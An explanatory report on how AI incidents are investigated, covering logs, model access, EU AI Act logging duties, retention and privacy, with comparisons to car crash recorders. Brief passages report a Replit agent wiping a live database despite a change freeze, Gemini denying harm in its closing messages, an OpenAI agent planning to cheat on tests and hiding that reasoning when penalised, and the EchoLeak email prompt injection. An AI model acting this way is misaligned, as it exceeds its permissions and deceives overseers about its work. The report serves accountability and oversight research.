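# Investigating AI failures: the logs, model access and computing power regulators need

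## What an investigation of an AI failure has to reconstruct

When an AI system causes harm, an AI incident investigation establishes what the system did and why. Regulators, the companies that build or use the systems, their insurers and outside researchers all carry out these investigations, but some have far more evidence than others. The methods come mostly from digital forensics (the recovery of evidence from computers) and from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. Some of the difficulties are specific to AI. A model can respond differently to the same request. The company whose customers are harmed often rents its model from another company and cannot look inside it, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. An investigator therefore needs records from the time of the failure, the exact model and its settings, enough access to test it,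 and the computing power to run it again.

### The parts of a deployed system

The central component of an AI system is its model, a very large set of learned numbers called weights. The weights and the model's architecture together determine how it behaves. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. Each particular set of weights is one model version, whatever product name the provider (the company that develops and supplies the model) sells it under. The output also depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word.

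A model receives more than what the user types. The code around the model, called the scaffold, combines the user's message and the conversation so far with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the developer or from the deployer (the firm that uses the system in its own work). The scaffold often adds documents it has fetched from a database or the web. All this reaches the model as one long text, its context. In an agent, the model can also answer with a tool call, a request to act through other software such as a browser, a database or a command line. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the next step. The logs are whatever the provider or deployer stores of all this, and a transcript is a full, ordered record of one agent run.

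In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, one of its users, during a freeze on changes. Published accounts attributed the loss to a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the incident offline from those accounts. In the rebuilt version, the agent wipes 1,206 live records when it runs the software's tests to check its own repair. A careful programmer would also run the tests, but the agent had a standing rule against changes and held credentials for the live system. The model, the shared database and the credentials may each have contributed to the loss, and each calls for a different repair.

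### Four questions

An investigator has to find out what happened, which version and settings were running, what caused the failure, and whether it would happen again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, drew up a similar but longer list after agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants to know which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, adds that investigators first need to know whether the record can be trusted, because tampering with an editable log leaves no visible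 sign.

Even establishing what happened is hard. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually because a number, a date or a model name was wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Investigators also cannot rely on the agent's own account. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 136 test sessions, and in 77 of them its closing message omitted or denied the harm.

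The version matters because a product can change while its name stays the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and found that it had become sycophantic. A month later Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI traced to a change in the system prompt. Someone who tested either product a few weeks earlier or later could have been testing a different system. Official incident forms do not always capture which version was running. The European Commission's form, one of several compared in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), has fields for a product's serial or batch number and its software and firmware versions, but these do not necessarily identify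 the weights the supplier was serving at the time of the failure.

As for cause, Wang and colleagues give a usable definition. Let $h$ be the harm, $H$ the hazard that a report blames, and $M$ the model. Then the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)],$$

where $do$ means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out, and does not merely observe it. The blame is right for model $M$ if $\tau_M$ is above zero. In the Replit rebuild, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary one.

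The definition uses rates because a single run proves little, which also makes it hard to judge whether a failure will recur. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and could not get it to behave identically twice, even when they held fixed every variable they controlled. When asked for a reminder, the agent could create a scheduled job or instead edit a file of periodic tasks. One rerun without the failure is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.

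### Sorting the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues offer the most developed scheme for breaking down the cause of a failure into things an investigator can check. They borrow from the study of human error in aviation, which traces an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits to one person's slip. Their version for AI agents has three kinds of cause.

System factors stay the same wherever the agent is used. They are the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold, and a fault in one of them can produce a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors vary with the occasion. They include the task as the user put it, the tools available and the information the agent encountered. A customer-service agent fails for a contextual reason if it gives generic advice because a limit on database queries kept it from seeing the order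 history. Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm, and are failures of observation, understanding, decision or execution. A coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook code that already exists (observation), fail to grasp that a subscription means billing people repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision), or omit error handling (execution). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour and don't claim that the agent has a human-like mind.

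Three kinds of information bear on these factors, and they do not overlap much:

- Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of every component. The user's prompts and any outside material in them point to contextual factors, while the system prompt and the scaffold's records point to system factors. The model's reasoning, responses and actions can bear on all three.
- System documentation and access covers change logs, internal artifacts such as the scaffold's code, the exact version and settings, and the means to run the model. The documents and artifacts speak to system factors. The settings and the running model serve mainly to reconstruct the incident.
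- Tool information (which tool, which version, what it allowed, what state it was in, what errors it returned) tells an investigator about context.

The evidence of a cognitive error is almost entirely in the transcript, so a company that kept excellent documentation but no transcripts could not establish that one had occurred.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers reported in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions, known as a prompt injection, could make the underlying model disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues can describe the failure under all three categories, but only in broad terms. The scaffold caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The attacker's text sat in an inbox that Copilot could read. The model either failed to tell the hidden commands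 from the user's requests, or told them apart and complied anyway. Investigators would need the logged email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to determine which happened, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences to check its patch.

The framework generates hypotheses but does not test them, and the paper works through only one case at length, EchoLeak, using only public information. The framework's weakest part is probably the cognitive category, which relies heavily on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. Ezell and colleagues concede that this text is not always a faithful account of why the model acted. Gruber and Hilgert also found that, for leading models such as Claude and Gemini, the provider returns a summary of the reasoning and keeps the original. The framework has gaps on security too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian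 and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, would add records of what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated which task to whom, and what agents said to one another. The memory records would help to identify tampering, and the delegation records would help to trace where a breach began. The messages between agents matter because a failure can arise from the way components interact even when each one works as intended.

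### A worked example: the financial adviser

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows a hypothetical case through a whole investigation. A regulated advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a document store from which it retrieves text, a history of its interactions with customers, and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks, it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

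They name five plausible causes. The techniques they describe suggest what evidence would separate them:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data (planted examples in the data that adapted the model) | Training examples that statistical methods link to the steering; weights that differ suspiciously from a known good version | Provider |
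| Corrupted entry in the document store | A dated copy of the store; steering that appears with the entry and stops without it | Advisory firm |
| Prompt injection | Foreign instructions in the recorded context, before the first bad recommendation | Advisory firm, if it logged the context |
| Model update | Steering that starts when the version changes; a difference between old and new versions on the same inputs | Provider |
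| Weak authorisation of the transaction tool | Records of tool calls and policy checks in which a forbidden transaction passes | Advisory firm |

An investigator should also consider that there may have been no attack and that a model working normally produced the harmful result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat this as the null hypothesis but list it last, and it deserves more weight than that suggests. By Wang and colleagues' count, 62 of 72 publicly reported agent incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker.

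Three parties investigate, each with a different level of access. The advisory firm has grey-box access, which covers the logs, prompts, settings and document store, but not the weights or training data. The model's provider has white-box access, which also includes the weights and training records. An outside regulator has black-box access, meaning only inputs and outputs, plus whatever the other two hand over.

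The provider links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding that Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate as high confidence. The firm finds with medium confidence that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. Using a stand-in model built to imitate the original, the regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. By then the provider has updated the model, so the regulator cannot examine the version that caused the harm.

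The reconstruction has to include these confidence levels, but nobody has measured them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate in large models and do not provide automatic proof. The firm's two findings also look less certain on a second reading. Its test clears the document only if the firm ran it on the version that was serving clients at the time. The checks ran as configured but still let an unauthorised transaction through, which suggests that the configuration was at fault. Poisoned data could explain the steering and a loose rule could explain the transaction, in which case retraining the model would fix only the steering.

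### What disappears first, and what stays out of reach

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first, an order of volatility that runs from processor state through memory to disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems, from the most fleeting layer to the most durable:

1. Accelerator memory, the working state of the AI chips, which may not outlast a single request.
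2. The assembled context. Unless the serving software logs it, it usually vanishes with the request.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which only a capture already running can catch.
4. The memory of the host computer, with the live state of the scaffold.
5. Serving and inference logs. These are usually easy to copy, provided they exist.
6. The document store, which changes as people add and remove documents.
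7. Stored tool-call traces and the agent's own accumulated memory.
8. Model weights and saved checkpoints from training.
9. Training data and the record of how the provider made the model.

Investigators should therefore collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence might reveal more. OpenClaw shows how quickly evidence in the upper layers can disappear. It keeps transcripts of its conversations on disk, but Gruber and Hilgert found that it does not store the context it gave the model, and that its clean-up routine deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. Some evidence was never in either company's possession. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring AI agents, points out that a web page carrying a prompt injection may have changed or disappeared before an investigator gets to it.

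Outsiders do badly at investigating AI failures because they often can't get the evidence they need. Model weights and training data last and often settle questions of poisoning or origin, but they usually stay with the provider, and the people who first notice the harm have neither. Evidence closest to the event survives only if someone set up recording beforehand. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that best explains a cause is often the hardest for an affected party to obtain.

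That is most true of causes inside the model, such as poisoned data. Many incidents are more like Replit's, where the deciding facts are in the deployer's own configuration and tool records, in the middle of the list. When Wang and colleagues ran five current models through 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, differences between the rebuilds accounted for 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the models for 2%. This doesn't rule out the models as a cause, because all five may share a weakness. Only their makers hold the training records that could show where it came from.

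## Inference logs: what they record and how long they are kept

An inference log is the stored record of a model's inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers. It provides most of what an investigator can learn about the moment of a failure. Companies create these logs mainly for billing, debugging and catching abuse, so a log can lack the field needed to tell two explanations of a failure apart. Companies may also delete it within a month.

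### The fields of a useful log

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, along with timestamps and session and component identifiers. The table lists the fields in such a log. Each field helps answer a question about a failure's cause that would be hard or impossible to settle without it.

| Field | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
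| Complete model input | Did the model disregard its instructions, or never receive them? |
| Retrieved content, as it read at the time | Did a false or planted document start the failure? |
| Chain of thought | Did the model misread the task, or understand it and choose badly? |
| Output, before any filtering | Did the harmful content come from the model or from later code? |
| Tool calls and results | Did the agent request the harmful action, and what had the tool returned before that? |
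| Filter decisions | Did a safeguard fail to detect the problem, or detect it without blocking it? |
| Version identifier | Did the behaviour begin with an update? |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Was the output typical for this input, or an unlucky draw? |
| Timestamps and step order | Which event came first? |

Logs can easily fail to record the complete input. In a long run, the scaffold may cut or summarise older text to make room, so a copy of the user's message and the system prompt's template may not show what the model received. From those copies alone, an investigator could not tell whether a standing rule, such as the Replit agent's freeze on changes, was still in the context when the agent acted.

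Tool records should include more than the call and the reply. Ezell and colleagues would also record the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction (the contents of a shopping cart, for example), and whether the agent logged in with the user's credentials, the developer's, or those of an account it had created itself. In one of their examples, a browser agent's log consists of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data-collection terms in an earlier session.

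The value of the chain of thought as evidence depends partly on how the provider trained the model. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the unit tests. The same work found that models penalised heavily for such reasoning could learn to hide it and still misbehave, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

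Sampling settings look like a technicality, but Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that an investigator may need the actual random draws as well. The demonstration is a four-step chain whose causes are known in advance. Step 0 has no effect on the outcome. Step 1 is a retrieval that yields $a_1 = 0$ or $1$ with equal probability. Step 2 again has no effect. Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise, giving $a_3$. The outcome is

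$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_3.$$

Suppose that in the recorded run both values were 1, so $y = 1$. If an investigator reruns the chain from step 0 with fresh randomness, the average outcome is ½, a change of −½. Rerunning it from the retrieval also gives −½. Step 0 appears to matter as much as the retrieval, even though it did nothing and the retrieval decided the outcome, because each rerun also redraws every later step. If the investigator reuses the original random draws, step 0 has an effect of zero and the retrieval still has an effect of −½.

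Even this method can mislead. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value and the two halves of the sum cancel. The retrieval then also shows an effect of zero, although it does influence the result. Investigators can distinguish this cancellation from a true absence of effect only by checking the recorded draws. Mahale has tested the method only on constructed chains, not on a live system.

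Mahale derives levels of record-keeping from this. At the lower level, an investigator can recover the steps of a run in order, which most monitoring products already allow. At the next level, the investigator can also rerun one step with a different action while keeping the original random draws for the rest of the run. Mahale argues that no one can say which component caused a decision without this ability. That seems right for a dispute about one decision, such as a refused loan, but many investigations need less. For example, Wang and colleagues used none of the original random draws when they compared rates of harm in their Replit rebuild.

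### Who holds which records

A company that builds a chatbot on its own model can hold nearly every field in the table. In most business systems, the provider and the deployer each hold some of these fields, much as in the financial adviser example, and the provider also holds the decisions of its own filters. Whoever operates a tool, such as an online shop or a payment service, has the tool's side of each exchange. Users know which permissions they granted and how they had set up their browser or computer. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such details, as many software companies do after a crash.

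A deployer's logs may contain little of an interaction's content. Microsoft describes the telemetry from its Copilot and Azure AI services as "metadata-first", meaning that it records who started an interaction, when, and which resources were involved. An investigator can use these records to establish which files an assistant opened, but needs the text that the model received to find out why it opened them.

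In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical hiring system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Under the EU AI Act, the firm that builds the hiring system is responsible for its compliance, but it does not control the model, which is the system's main component, and depends on the model's supplier for much of the technical information that would demonstrate compliance.

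When agents hand work to one another, no single log captures the complete decision, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026). Mahale proposes, as a minimum remedy, that every step carry an identifier for the run, a step number, and the identifier of the step whose output it used. This works across companies only if each company passes the identifiers on.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

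The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk AI systems, a class that includes systems for selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people remotely by their biometrics. They sit in three articles:

- Article 12 governs design. On the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the text requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for the provider's monitoring after sale, and for the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.
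- Article 19 binds providers. As reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it obliges them to keep these logs, so far as the logs are under their control, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, data protection law in particular, can set a different period.
- Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, with the same minimum and the same exceptions, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page shows. Under both articles, financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

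The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

These articles do not define an event, and they list the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. For those systems, Article 12(3) requires the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not require the model version or its settings. The articles list no fields for systems that score creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

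Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which is weaker than Dehghantanha and Homayoun's reading that it requires enough to reconstruct how the system functioned. Mahale examined each of the three monitoring purposes and found that none of them covers the components inside a system. A provider could therefore log enough to comply and still be unable to say which retrieval or tool call determined a decision. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a bare list of events may meet the recording duty without showing that anyone could have understood the decision and stepped in.

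The retention rule also has gaps. The articles do not fix when the six months begin. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so the description of a system's design can be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did. Companies must keep only the logs "under their control", so when several companies share the evidence, no single one has to keep the whole trace.

Personal agents fall almost entirely outside the Act's logging rules. *Right to History* (2026) points out that Article 12 assumes a central provider, but no provider controls the log of an agent running on someone's own hardware. The paper treats the user as both provider and deployer. That is too broad for private use, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. So a person whose home assistant deletes a relative's files had no duty under Article 26 to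 keep a log.

### Technical standards on logging

The Act leaves much of its technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its *Official Journal*, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. However, the European Commission's request for a logging standard does not specify what logs should contain. As Mahale points out, the Commission's 32-word specification tells the standards bodies to cover the elements of Article 12, which also leaves the content open.

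The standards bodies have gone further than the request. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two linked texts. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026. prEN 18229-1, a European draft, builds on that standard and links it to the AI Act. The contents list of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings for events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, storage and retention, and privacy. It also connects logging requirements to levels of traceability. National standards bodies could comment on the draft until 20 August 2026.

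iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. That is about six months before the first logging duties apply, which leaves little time to rebuild a scaffold that never stored its assembled context. It is also three months after the Commission's request expires, by the date in the Commission's own register.

In the meantime, companies have guidance such as the non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). AESIA advises them to assess what their own system needs to record. Its list of common attributes includes a unique identifier, the user or system that logged the event, and the context in which the record was created. A company could record all three and still not know which model version was running.

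### General-purpose models and the Chinese rules

The EU's three logging articles do not cover general-purpose models as such. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a rented model, the bank has duties under Articles 12 and 19, but the model's supplier does not unless it also provides a high-risk system. The Act does require suppliers of general-purpose models to document things like architecture, training and evaluation, and those with the most capable models must report serious incidents, but it sets no minimum period for keeping their inference logs. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, which Ezell and colleagues quote, would have had companies report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", and a company that has already deleted its logs can reconstruct less of that chain.

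China's rules cover more services but were written for other purposes. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators, including online AI services, to keep logs of network operation and security events for at least six months. The law does not specify that these logs include prompts, reasoning or model versions. The country's measures on labelling synthetic content, in force since September 2025, are aimed at AI. They allow a provider to supply generated material without a visible label if a user asks for it, but the provider must keep logs, including who received it, for at least six months. Those logs help the authorities trace a fake image to a person but do little to explain why a model failed. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also restrict retention, forbidding providers to unlawfully keep input and usage records that could identify a user.

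### What the main providers keep

How long a provider keeps the text usually depends on its contract. In August 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. OpenAI's default for businesses using its programming interface was also 30 days that year, and Google kept prompts and outputs from its Gemini interface for 55 days to monitor abuse. Such terms change quickly. At the end of August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for five years if they allowed it to train on them. An investigator therefore has to find the terms that applied to the particular product and account on the day of the failure.

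All of these default periods are far shorter than six months, so a deployer with a duty under Article 26(6) needs to keep its own log rather than rely on its supplier's copy.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. Hospitals, banks and law firms have obvious reasons to want this. But after an incident, the provider has no text to hand over, and the customer's log may lack the original chain of thought and the provider's filter decisions. Ezell and colleagues concede that a comprehensive investigation may be impossible in such cases.

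The longer retention periods for flagged content mainly help investigators look into misuse. A classifier that detects breaches of a usage policy is unlikely to flag an agent that wipes a database while running routine tests, so the logs of most accidents are kept only for the shortest period.

### What storage would cost

Storage cost is a poor reason to delete text early. We can estimate it for one million long agent runs, each with 200 model calls. We assume that the context starts at 10,000 tokens (a token is about four characters of text) and grows by 1,000 tokens with each call, half written by the model and half returned by tools. We also assume four bytes per token, a kilobyte of metadata per call, and a storage price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month, about the list price of ordinary cloud storage.

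A logger that saves the whole context at every call stores the early text 200 times over:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{200}(10{,}000 + 1{,}000k) = 22.1 \text{ million tokens per run.}$$

A logger that saves each new piece of text once stores only 210,000 tokens. The table gives the results, without compression.

| What the log stores | Per run | One million runs | Six months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
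| Each new piece of text, once | 1.04 MB | 1.04 TB | $144 | $2,870 |
| The whole context at every call | 88.6 MB | 88.6 TB | $12,200 | $245,000 |
| New text, plus a 500 kB screenshot per call | 101 MB | 101 TB | $13,900 | $279,000 |
| New text, plus the full set of word probabilities behind each output token | 20 GB | 20,000 TB | $2.8 million | $55 million |

If each run costs a dollar, a million runs cost a million dollars, and keeping the full context of every call for six months adds 1.2%. The cheapest method is safe only if the scaffold never rewrites earlier text. If it does, the log has to include the rewritten version.

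The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability. Few companies would pay to store all these probabilities, and few need to, because an investigator with the exact model and the recorded input can recompute them. These figures exclude the cost of staff to secure the logs, search them and remove personal data, which could easily exceed the cost of the disks.

### Privacy and the New York Times order

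Privacy is the more serious objection. A complete agent log can contain a user's medical questions, the contents of an inbox, and messages from people who never chose to deal with an AI system. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may collect only the personal data they need for their purpose, and may keep it only as long as they need it. Both rules are hard to reconcile with incident investigation, because nobody knows beforehand which run will fail or which field in the log will explain the failure. Mahale's specification would keep records for ten years, and the paper acknowledges that it has not examined the conflict with the regulation.

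Removing names from logs only partly protects privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. They also point out that the more information a company removes from a log, the less of an incident anyone can trace.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that the system reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order was unusually broad, covering chats that users had deleted themselves and data from business customers of OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover customers with zero data retention or users of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. OpenAI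 objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who were not involved in the lawsuit, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June.

The general hold lasted less than five months. On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, except for certain accounts that the publishers had identified. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

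Both sides of the retention debate can cite the case. It shows that a provider can suspend deletion across a product with hundreds of millions of users when a court orders it. It also confirms the fear that logs kept for one purpose end up serving another, since users who had deleted their chats could not have expected a newspaper's lawyers to have any claim on them. The hold is also limited as a tool for incident investigators, because it came too late to preserve anything OpenAI had already deleted.

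### Tiered retention and its critics

As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident calls for further investigation. Developers would keep logs longer from the start for agents doing riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, making purchases through a user's accounts or reading material about weapons. Zero data retention would remain available only to customers who met restrictive criteria.

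An extension helps only if someone notices the failure before the default period ends. Automated monitoring will not always catch it in time. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and monitors caught the rest. Harm that builds up slowly is harder still to catch in time. With a 30-day limit, the logs of the fictional financial adviser's first bad recommendations could have been deleted before the unauthorised transaction drew attention to them.

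Longer retention for risky work has a different drawback, because financial and medical conversations are among those users most want deleted. Ezell and colleagues expect strict conditions on zero data retention to reduce misuse, but a hospital that passes every check can still have an accident. A more useful condition might require the customer to keep a complete log under its own control, and the provider to return the version identifier and filter decisions with each response so that the customer can store them.

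A company could also keep some fields of a log longer than others. Version identifiers, sampling settings, filter decisions and timestamps take up little space and reveal much less about a person than the text does, so the company could keep them for years after deleting the conversation. An investigator could use these fields alone to check whether a rise in blocked outputs began with a model update. They would contain almost no trace of a prompt injection, because the evidence for that is in the deleted text.

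## What mandatory recorders have shown in cars and financial trading

Car makers and trading firms have worked under detailed recording rules for much longer than AI companies. A car's crash recorder saves a few seconds of speed and braking data, while a market's audit trail tracks each order until it is filled or cancelled. In the best-documented crashes involving automated driving, the car had recorded most of what investigators needed, but whether they received it depended largely on the company.

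### What the car rules require

An event data recorder, usually part of the airbag controller, keeps a short, constantly updated record of driving data and saves it when the car crashes. US law sets the format but does not require a recorder. According to *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had one anyway. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to have recorders that meet UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021).

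Cars that drive themselves for part of a trip need a further record of whether the person or the car was driving. The UN's rules call the system that keeps this record a data storage system for automated driving. The table compares the rules in force with a broader UN draft.

| Rule | What starts a recording | What the car must store | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash recorder, older format | A speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag firing | Speed, throttle and braking for 5 seconds, twice a second | Still allowed for new cars |
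| US crash recorder, newer format | The same | The same data for 20 seconds, ten times a second | Phased in from September 2028 to September 2031 |
| UN Regulation 160, crash recorder | The same, or the firing of a device that protects pedestrians | Similar data for 5 seconds, with room for three events | In force |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | The system switching on or off, a request that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a severe failure | The event, its reason, date and time, and the software version | In force |
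| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving generally | The same kinds of event, with fuller recording around a collision | Time-stamped events, vehicle and sensor data, and camera images | Not yet in force |

None of the rules in force requires a record of what the driving software perceived or why it chose an action. Regulation 160 excludes sound, video, date, time and location. Safety groups and insurers asked NHTSA to add data on driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, but the agency said this was outside the scope of its 2024 rule. The data stored under Regulation 157 can show that the software was in control when the car hit someone, but not whether it had detected the person.

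UN negotiators adopted the broader rules in June 2026, and according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to take effect in about a month. Regulation 185 will take longer because the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. A correction to the drafts, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event, although negotiators amended the recording specifications again before the June vote. CLEPA, which represents the suppliers who build these systems, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud costs.

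### Five seconds or twenty

The US debate over how much time car recorders should cover shows how hard it is to decide this before anyone knows what will go wrong. Congress ordered a review in 2015. Researchers at Virginia Tech then found that a five-second record missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. A 20-second record would capture the driver's actions in 90% of the cases they studied.

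The longer record adds little data for the seven kinds the rule covers. Going from five seconds at two samples a second to twenty seconds at ten a second raises the number of readings of each kind from 11 to 201, counting the first. That adds 1,330 readings in all, or about 1.3 kilobytes per crash. Manufacturers replied that many recorders store far more than seven kinds of data, and General Motors put the increase for its own recorder at more than elevenfold. Manufacturers also said that a longer record needs more backup power, because a crash can cut off the battery while the recorder is still saving.

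NHTSA first set a September 2027 deadline for the new recorder format and dismissed the concern that companies might switch their recorders off to avoid it. Seventeen months later, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) cited that risk among the reasons for a slower schedule, under which the last large manufacturers will comply in full almost sixteen years after Congress acted. NHTSA estimated that the upgrade would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Because the format is mandatory only for companies that choose to record, they can use the option of switching recorders off to bargain over it.

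### Tempe: the software's view, second by second

On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An ordinary crash recorder would probably have saved nothing. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may be too mild to trigger one. In this case the arithmetic is simple. If a car of mass $M$ hits a person and bicycle of combined mass $m$ at speed $v$ and carries them along, it slows by

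$$\Delta v = v\,\frac{m}{M+m} \approx 63 \times \frac{80}{2{,}380} \approx 2 \text{ km/h},$$

assuming 2,300 kg for the car and 80 kg for the person and bicycle. The trigger is 8 km/h.

Uber's development software stored far more than any rule required. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, received the data for the whole trip and asked Uber for a playback of what the sensors had registered. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the result:

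| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
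| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The radar had detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and never classified her as a pedestrian. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

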